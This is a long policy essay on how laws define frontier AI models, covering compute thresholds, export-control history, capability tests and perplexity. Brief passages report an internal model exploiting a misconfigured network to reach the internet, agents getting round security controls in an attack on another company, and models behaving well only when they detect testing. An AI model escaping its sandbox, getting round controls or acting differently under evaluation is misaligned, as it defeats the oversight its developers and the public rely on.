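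In the EU, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but a model below it can also be classified that way. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a model poses systemic risk "if it meets any of the following conditions": it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission designates it after considering criteria such as its size, test results and number of users. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

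This form tends to cover too many models rather than too few. Every general-purpose model above the line is covered unless its provider successfully argues that it shouldn't be, and models below the line can be covered too. In principle, this form deals well with a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but only if the Commission finds out about the model. It also leaves a developer below the line less certain whether its model is covered.

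President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained two definitions. The main one described a "dual-use foundation model" in general terms. The model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, be useful in many contexts, and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model also met the last condition if it could easily be modified to perform that well, and safeguards in the released version did not exempt it. These two provisions made it much harder to escape the definition by training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

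Companies couldn't easily tell whether they met this description, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set precise technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023).

The rule covered a general-purpose model if, and only if, its training used more than 10^26 operations. This is the easiest kind of definition to apply, since a developer needs to know only one number. But it can exclude a dangerous model just below the threshold and include a harmless one just above it, and nobody has the discretion to correct either error. The lower threshold for biological models shows that the drafters saw part of the problem, since a specialised model can be dangerous with a thousandth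 of the compute.

The general test had little time to prove itself. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The first model to pass 10^26, according to Maldonado, was xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month. (The reporting duty also covered models still in training.)

California's SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows what happens when legislators combine conditions. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two conditions:

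- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations; or
- its developer used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

Adding a condition with "or" can only make a category larger. The second condition was meant to keep the bill from missing strong models as developers learned to build them with less compute. But it compared models to a fixed 2024 standard while ordinary models kept improving. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics expected the condition to catch smaller and less capable models over time.

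The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced the second condition with one about cost and joined the two with "and". To be covered, a model now had to have used more than 10^26 operations, and the computation had to have cost more than $100 million at average market prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A separate clause covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

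Adding a condition with "and" can narrow a category but not widen it. At first the cost condition would have made no difference, because more than 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. Each time the price halves, the compute a model must exceed to be covered doubles, first to 2 × 10^26 operations and then to 4 × 10^26. The bill allowed a state agency to change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million, apart from adjustments for inflation. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover efficient new models, the cost condition would still have excluded most of them.

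The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this change "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* and thought it severely weakened the bill. The critics also had a reasonable worry, since a rule meant for a few exceptional models could have ended up covering hundreds of ordinary ones. Whether the standard should stay fixed at 2024 depends on what the category is for. If it is meant to cover models that could help someone make a weapon, the May version was right to keep the 2024 standard, because a model that matches a dangerous 2024 model can do the same harm in 2028, even if better models exist by then. But if the purpose is to watch models whose abilities nobody yet understands, a model that merely matches the best of 2024 no longer belongs in the category.

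Maldonado notes that New York's RAISE Act also began with a $100 million cost condition, which the March 2026 amendments removed.

### How a limit on supercomputers became useless

The United States has used computing power as a legal trigger before. During the 1990s it required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, which might use them to design weapons. It defined "powerful" in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. MTOPS measures speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

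McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limit's history for the Congressional Research Service:

| Year | Speed above which an export needed a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
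| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

(The figures from 1996 onwards are for the group of countries that included Russia and China. Some of the increases took effect several months after the president announced them.)

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. Without the increases, American companies would have needed a licence to sell an office computer in Moscow.

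The US government raised its export limit on computer speed to match the market, which had little to do with danger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) examined the increase of August 2000. The computer industry had told the government that a machine of 26,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) would be widely available early the next year, so the government set the limit at 28,000. An earlier study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 military applications that ran on computers up to that speed. The president's report to Congress covered only 22 applications and didn't explain how other countries' ability to run them would affect national security.

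The limit also applied to each machine separately, so a country that couldn't buy one fast computer could buy many slower ones and connect them. By 1999, engineers could link cheap, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective, although officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that such clusters were harder to operate than to build.

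The measure was also becoming less accurate. MTOPS described a computer's theoretical speed. GAO's earlier *Export Controls* report (1998) explained that it did not show how fast a particular machine would run a particular program. The measure depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and left out other things that affect speed, such as how quickly data travel between the processor and the memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

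The government had known about these problems since at least 1995, when a study it commissioned warned that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. By the spring of 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank had all called for the government to drop it. President Clinton also favoured ending the controls, but a 1998 statute required them. Defenders of MTOPS replied that everyone understood it and that nobody had a clearly better measure. They were partly right, since none of the three alternatives a government committee had considered would have solved the problem of clusters. President Bush replaced MTOPS with a new formula in February 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

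In this case officials could easily revise the number, and did so seven times in ten years, but replacing the metric took another four years. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that AI laws provide for both kinds of change, so that a regulator can adopt a different metric when the old one stops working.

A threshold for training compute doesn't have quite the same flaw. It counts all the operations used to train a model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by linking small computers together. But distillation and long reasoning may weaken it in a similar way, because they make a model more powerful in ways that its own training total doesn't fully reflect.

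### Defining a category by what is unfamiliar

A law can avoid choosing a number by regulating whatever the government doesn't yet know about. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. The law defines any chemical not on the list as "new", and a company needs the agency's clearance before manufacturing it.

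This definition does well on several of the six tests. A company can check the list before it makes a chemical, and outsiders usually can too. The category also updates itself, since a chemical stops being new once it is on the list. Under a similar law for AI, regulators would concentrate on models that might have unexpected abilities, and stop treating a model as frontier once they understood it.

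But a chemical gets onto the list because somebody has manufactured it, not because it is safe, so a government also needs rules for known dangers. Models are also harder to list than chemicals. Two samples of benzene are the same substance, but a developer may update a model every few weeks, and someone has to decide how large a change makes it a new model. According to *Legal Considerations*, a law of this kind would probably have to either use a proxy for unknown abilities, which brings back the problems of the other triggers, or let a regulator classify models one by one.

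The EU has adopted part of this idea. As Maldonado points out, the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. But a model can leave the category because a competitor has released a better one, even if nobody has learned anything new about the first model's risks.

### Six test cases

The following imaginary models make it easier to compare triggers. The compute figures are only illustrations.

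| Case | Model | Training compute | Difficulty for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A very large model that a rich company sells to the public | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | None: any law on frontier models should cover it |
| B | A small model distilled from A, with much of A's ability | 10^24 FLOP | Its own training used little compute |
| C | A mid-sized model that becomes very capable when it reasons for a long time | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Much of its ability depends on inference compute |
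| D | A model as strong as A that only its developer's staff use | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | The developer never releases it |
| E | A model as strong as A from a company with billions in investment and no revenue | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | The company looks small in its accounts |
| F | A weak model that screens job applicants | 10^21 FLOP | It can treat people unfairly but couldn't cause a catastrophe |

The interim test in Executive Order 14110 and both versions of SB 1047 would have covered A, D and E, because none of them depended on a model's release or its developer's revenue. SB 53 imposes its stricter duties only on developers that meet both the compute threshold and the revenue condition, so the developer of E would be exempt from them.

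Neither the executive order's interim test nor the final version of SB 1047 would have covered B or C. The May version of the bill is harder to apply. Its drafters wanted to include strong models that took little compute to train, but the condition they wrote was that the *amount of computing power* be large enough to make strong performance likely. Much of B's strength comes from A's outputs, and much of C's comes from long reasoning, so a developer could have argued that neither met the condition, and a court might have had to decide. F falls far below all these thresholds, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on a law about hiring.

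## Training compute as the test

Training compute is a convenient trigger, which is why the EU and all three American states rely on it. But 10^26 operations produce a much more capable model now than they did in 2023, and more companies can afford them.

### Estimating the total

At about six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

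6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American states' threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a real model of about this size, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the chips reach. If 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second run for 65 days at 40 percent of peak, the total is again about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The two methods use different records, so anyone with access to both sets can check one estimate against the other.

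Neither method is exact, and the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. The guidelines also count all operations equally, regardless of their precision. Many chips do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a developer that switches to it can get closer to the threshold without training longer.

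### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

No model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced it. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for either the American figure or the European one. Bertuzzi (2026) points out in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's figure also dates from 2023.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March of that year, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The EU threshold was about half that amount, so it covered leading models already on sale, while the American threshold was about five times that amount and would apply only to future models.

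Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take about 17 months for frontier models to cross a tenfold gap between two compute thresholds.

### The case for compute

A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large training run, so it knows months ahead whether the law will apply. It can then plan its safety tests and security before there is a model to steal or misuse.

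Compute is also easier for a government to monitor and control than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises the usual argument. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the operations used in training can be counted. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace.

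The threshold also excludes small developers, so they don't need a separate exemption. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as in the worked example. A university laboratory is unlikely to spend that much on training a model.

Bommasani and colleagues accept a narrower version of this case. They advise against using compute alone, but think it could serve as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny. They also think it is probably the best of the resource-based measures, because dataset size and training cost are harder to compare across companies.

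### More models above the threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It came out three months after the release of Grok 3, the first model above that threshold. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010. As the largest run grows, the whole distribution shifts upward and more models exceed a fixed threshold.

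The projection is very uncertain. Epoch AI's scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models for 2027, and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The counts include only notable models that had their own new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it count as one. A law that treated each variant separately would cover more models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts from the world's total supply of AI computing power and gets a similar result. It forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

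It is hard to tell whether these forecasts are on course. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 had 33 entries in June 2025, and there is no reliable newer count. In May 2026, Sexton could still identify only a handful of models thought to be above 10^26. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, only slightly above Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. The median projection was that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year, reaching about 2 × 10^27 by early 2026.

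Developers may have made such a run without publishing the details. They have also spent their compute in other ways. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier trend. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5, the newer flagship, was also below the American threshold.

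Maldonado objects that covering a couple of hundred models would impose audits and paperwork on developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk. As with SB 1047's fixed 2024 standard, how strong this objection is depends on whether the law is meant to monitor the leading models or to prevent a particular harm. If it is meant to prevent harm, critics would need evidence that models of this strength are harmless, and the number of models covered is not evidence of that.

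### The same ability from less compute

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose it falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

after two years. A model with that ability would be far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

Until recently, a common estimate was that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates that nearly agree: a halving every eight months from Epoch AI, about fourfold a year from Amodei, and about threefold a year from a study of open models. Later that month, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold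 a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an American institute that works on AI risk, estimates sixtyfold.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What 10^26 becomes after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
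| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If we use Ho's best guess instead of the assumed threefold rate, the compute needed for an ability that once took 10^26 operations would also fall below the EU threshold within about a year. At the fiftyfold rate, it would fall within two years below even the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

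Ho doesn't much trust the exact figure. Developers rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks go out of use quickly, and a critic showed that the rate in one of Ho's own papers might be up to nine times too high. Ho also points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain between two models with fairly similar designs.

Part of the explanation may be that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a developer with little compute won't get the full gain, and the threshold will become outdated more slowly than the table suggests.

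Better data may explain more of it, including data generated by larger models. Ho's example of distillation is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. DistilBERT is tiny by modern standards, so the ratio may not carry over to frontier models. If it did, a model that nearly matched one trained with 10^26 operations would need only 3 × 10^24. The larger model has to be trained first, and the law will normally cover its developer, but it may never cover the developer that makes the copy.

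These two kinds of ageing need opposite corrections. A threshold meant to follow the few leading models should rise with the frontier, from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years of fivefold annual growth. If the threshold is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, it should instead fall to 10^24 over the same two years, at Ho's rate. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 2,500.

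Legislators and their advisers disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Some researchers have recommended moving it to 10^26 with periodic reviews. In California, a bill, AB 1, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and larger training runs are a reason to raise it, so the Act doesn't settle which way it should move. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any change.

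### What to count

The formula gives the compute used in one training run, but a modern model takes many runs to produce, and the developer also uses other models to write its data and grade its answers. Someone has to decide which of these computations belong in the total. The Commission's guidelines, the most detailed so far on this question, include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

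| Computation | In the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
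| Training a separate model to grade answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. The exemption is practical, but it means two identical models can have different compute totals if one developer published its synthetic data and the other kept it private.

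A failed training run seems to belong in the last row if the developer discards the weights. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the failed model, the earlier operations helped produce the new weights and should count.

Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, because the model uses it both to generate practice attempts and to learn from them. Suppose a model generates ten tokens for every one it learns from. For each token it learns from, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and learning takes six, so a developer that counted only the learning would leave out 77 percent of the total. The Commission's general rule suggests that both count. California's definition doesn't specify which parts of reinforcement learning count, and this could determine whether a model near 10^26 operations is covered.

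It is also unclear how a training compute test should treat learning after release. The AI Act's recital on training compute refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", which suits a model whose weights stay fixed once customers have it. A model that updated its weights every night from customers' corrections could use a lot more training compute after release, and the recital gives no clear way to count it. An agent that keeps written notes on what has worked can get better at its job without any training compute.

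The guidelines also make no provision for a model that does research. They exclude from the compute total experiments that help only "through lessons learnt by humans". Suppose an AI agent runs a thousand small experiments and finds a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train its next model. No human learned the lesson, so a literal reading would include the experiments in the total. The developer could reply that this is ordinary exploratory research, which the exception was meant to cover. The experiments may use little compute today, but they will use more as companies automate more of their research. In any case, the new design will make the next model stronger for the same compute.

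### Whose figures these are

All these totals come from the developers. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on self-reported compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to verify it. Later sections cover how an inspector might verify it.

Outside estimates are a poor substitute for officially reported figures. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* identified only one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP, although outside researchers estimated that several others had passed that level.

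When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When its researchers tried this on models with known compute, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. Epoch AI's speculative range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold, so the public can't tell from this estimate whether the model passed it.

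### Compute used after training

The simplest way to get more out of a trained model is to let it try many times and have a checker pick out a correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts would have a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. Repeated attempts help only where a checker can recognise a right answer, for example by testing whether a program runs.

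By some accounts, inference already uses more computing power than training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four to one and predicts that it will rise. A November 2026 item on Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The compute thresholds exclude inference, except that the EU counts it when the output becomes private training data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hypothetical ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length.

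Legislators couldn't close this gap by adding inference compute to the existing totals. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes ten million tokens during one long task uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is one five-millionth of the EU threshold, so no single task would come near it. Adding up all of a model's tasks would mostly measure how much people use it, and a popular chatbot that writes poems would look more dangerous than an agent that breaks into a power station.

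Ansari proposes giving the companies that run models duties of their own. The paper rates 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring what models do, verifying what companies report about them, and enforcing limits. Fifteen of these build at least partly on technology already in commercial use. In one version of the proposal, cloud companies would have to identify their customers and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies already meter usage to bill their customers.

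This rating shows only that the underlying technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it against people who want to get round it. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The mechanisms also depend on the company cooperating. None is adequate against a government that runs a model and wants to hide what it does, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model itself.

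Regulating inference compute also poses practical problems. A cloud company has few customers large enough to train a frontier model, but it may handle enormous numbers of small requests for answers, many of them sent by other programs. Monitoring those requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the length of a training run does. A person who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't use a cloud company. Identifying large customers therefore looks feasible fairly soon, but a general rule on inference compute does not.

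### How the thresholds handle cases A, B and C

Training compute works well as a test for Model A, the rich company's public model. The model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds, and its developer cannot plausibly dispute the count.

Model B, the small model distilled from A, used 10^24 FLOP in its own training, so the American laws don't cover it. In the EU, whether B is covered depends on how much text A generated for its training. Suppose A uses a trillion parameters for each token. Generating 100 billion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings B's total to 1.2 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Generating five trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts B over it, provided the data stay private. B's developer may be unable to calculate this total, because a company that buys A's answers through a public interface usually doesn't know how many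 parameters A has.

Model C, the mid-sized model that reasons for a long time, used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that it poses systemic risk, while the American states don't cover it. The EU classifies C correctly partly because its threshold happens to be low enough. If a developer could build C with a tenth of the compute a year later, as Ho's best guess implies, the new version would be below both thresholds and just as capable.

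### Whether a coarse filter is enough

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems, but reply that the threshold only has to identify which models need closer review. A developer that crosses it runs tests and reports the results, and a regulator can then drop the duties for models that turn out to be harmless. Ansari, who wants rules for inference, also regards training compute as a useful first screen. On this view, a filter can be wrong fairly often as long as it is easy to apply and better tests follow.

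This is a good answer to over-inclusion, but it does much less for under-inclusion. If only models above the threshold go on to the second stage, a dangerous model below it is never tested. The defence therefore also needs a way to send models below the threshold to the second stage. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 based on its capabilities. The American state laws have no such provision, so in California the filter is also the final decision for B and C.

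A state could lower the threshold and keep the first duties light. How much work this adds depends on how low the threshold is. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and a regulator could hardly examine each of them closely. The 33 models above 10^25 in June 2025 came from only 12 developers, according to Rijo. A threshold at that level would have covered C and added a little paperwork for a few large companies, but it would still have missed B unless the state also counted the text that A generated.

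## Capability and danger as the test

A law can also classify models by what they can do. Such a law could cover a small distilled model that a compute threshold misses, and leave out a large model that turned out mediocre. But people call a model "dangerous" for three different reasons, and a test for one can give the wrong answer about the others.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A model's *capability* is what it can do when a skilled user tries to get the most out of it. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do when nobody is steering it closely. *Risk* is the chance of harm, weighted by how bad the harm would be. It depends on capability and propensity, but also on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

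*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured network to gain limited internet access. The model needed capability to exploit the mistake, and its propensity explains why it did so instead of stopping at the barrier. The risk depended on what it could reach once it was online. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Stronger safeguards can lower the risk without making a model less capable.

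Capability matters most when the danger is a person using a model to make weapons, because that person supplies the intent. For an agent that works unsupervised, propensity, or what the model tends to do, matters as much as capability. Executive Order 14110 listed evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities, but a model could have that ability and never use it. Legislators still have good reasons to base their tests on capability. Anyone who holds a model's weights can change its propensities with a little fine-tuning, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

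### The EU's capability test

The EU's 10^25 threshold is a proxy for the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical methods can also show that a model has them. The Commission can go further and designate a model whose capabilities *or impact* it finds equivalent to that standard, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

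Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for such a decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
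- the number of registered end users

*Legal Considerations* notes that these criteria mix technical inputs with capability and other factors. Only the evaluations measure capability directly. Parameters, data and compute describe what went into the model, while user numbers indicate how many people a failure could affect, which is part of risk. A fairly ordinary model with very many users could therefore qualify through its impact.

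Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider that wants to rebut the compute presumption must argue in its notification to the Commission that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model whose provider rebutted the presumption would not be on the list, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a model whose provider had never notified the Commission.

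### What a test score means

A capability test ties the legal definition more closely to the harm than a measure of training compute does. A regulator worried about cyberattacks can give a model software with known flaws and count how many it finds. A given result means the same whether the model was trained with 10^26 operations or a hundredth as many.

The definition can name a test and a score, or it can describe the ability in general terms and leave the judgement to officials or courts. *Legal Considerations* suggests that specific criteria suit an agency's regulation better than a statute, especially if they need frequent updates. Criteria based on a test would need them, because a test no longer shows which model is stronger once every new model scores near the top, as has happened with FrontierMath.

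Researchers get round this by combining many tests. Anson Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, and Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the expected score is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores on record. Take two models with capabilities of 130 and 150, and let a be 0.1. On a benchmark of difficulty 140 they would score 27 and 73 percent. On one of difficulty 100 they would score 95 and 99 percent, so the easier benchmark barely separates them. Harder benchmarks can join the scale later, as long as some models have taken both the old and the new ones.

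A regulation could refer to such an index, but its scores are less reliable than they look. The units have no natural meaning, so ten points near the bottom may not be the same gain as ten points near the top. A new set of benchmarks can shift every model's score. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. The index also measures general ability rather than danger, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would still need a test of biology.

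Any test score comes too late for duties that apply during training, such as guarding the model's weights. Further fine-tuning or better tools can also change the score.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model can carry out an attack in 2 percent of independent attempts. If a tester makes ten attempts, there is an 82 percent chance that all of them fail, and the tester may record that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Better prompts and a little fine-tuning can raise the success rate further. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers made a serious effort. A law that specifies a score would also have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the access that testers get.

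### The incentive not to look

If finding a danger brings a model under the law, a developer has a reason not to find it. Imagine a developer that sees a 30 percent chance that a $1 million test will reveal a regulated ability, and expects regulation to cost it $50 million. The expected cost of testing is

$1 million + 0.3 × $50 million = $16 million

and the developer can avoid all of it by leaving the test undone. It doesn't have to lie to anyone. It may even believe that the model is harmless.

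Companies do have other reasons to look for dangers, such as their reputation, their liability and their staff's convictions, and some publish what they find. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the official summary of the California bill AB 1, points out how much now depends on this goodwill. The summary says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. A lawyer told Newsweek for *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) that hundreds of agents had coordinated in that attack, got round security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. If the reporting duty doesn't clearly cover a case like that, a duty that begins only when a developer recognises a danger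 won't be reliable either.

Legislators can weaken the incentive by using something other than the test result to decide who has to test. AB 1 would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. It identifies those models by training compute, so skipping the test would not exempt a developer whose model is above the threshold.

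The EU's presumption gives providers different incentives to test above and below its threshold. A provider above 10^25 has a reason to run tests, since a weak result supports a rebuttal, but no reason to run them well, because any ability the testers fail to bring out helps its case. For a provider below the threshold, test results can only count against it in classification. The Commission would have to check how thoroughly providers above the threshold tested, and whether those below it tested at all.

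### Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts data, which doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous abilities in advance. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, the quality of the predictions should give some evidence even about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

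Suppose that a text has T tokens, and that the model gave the token that actually came next at each position a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T
perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4's loss was 0.91. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

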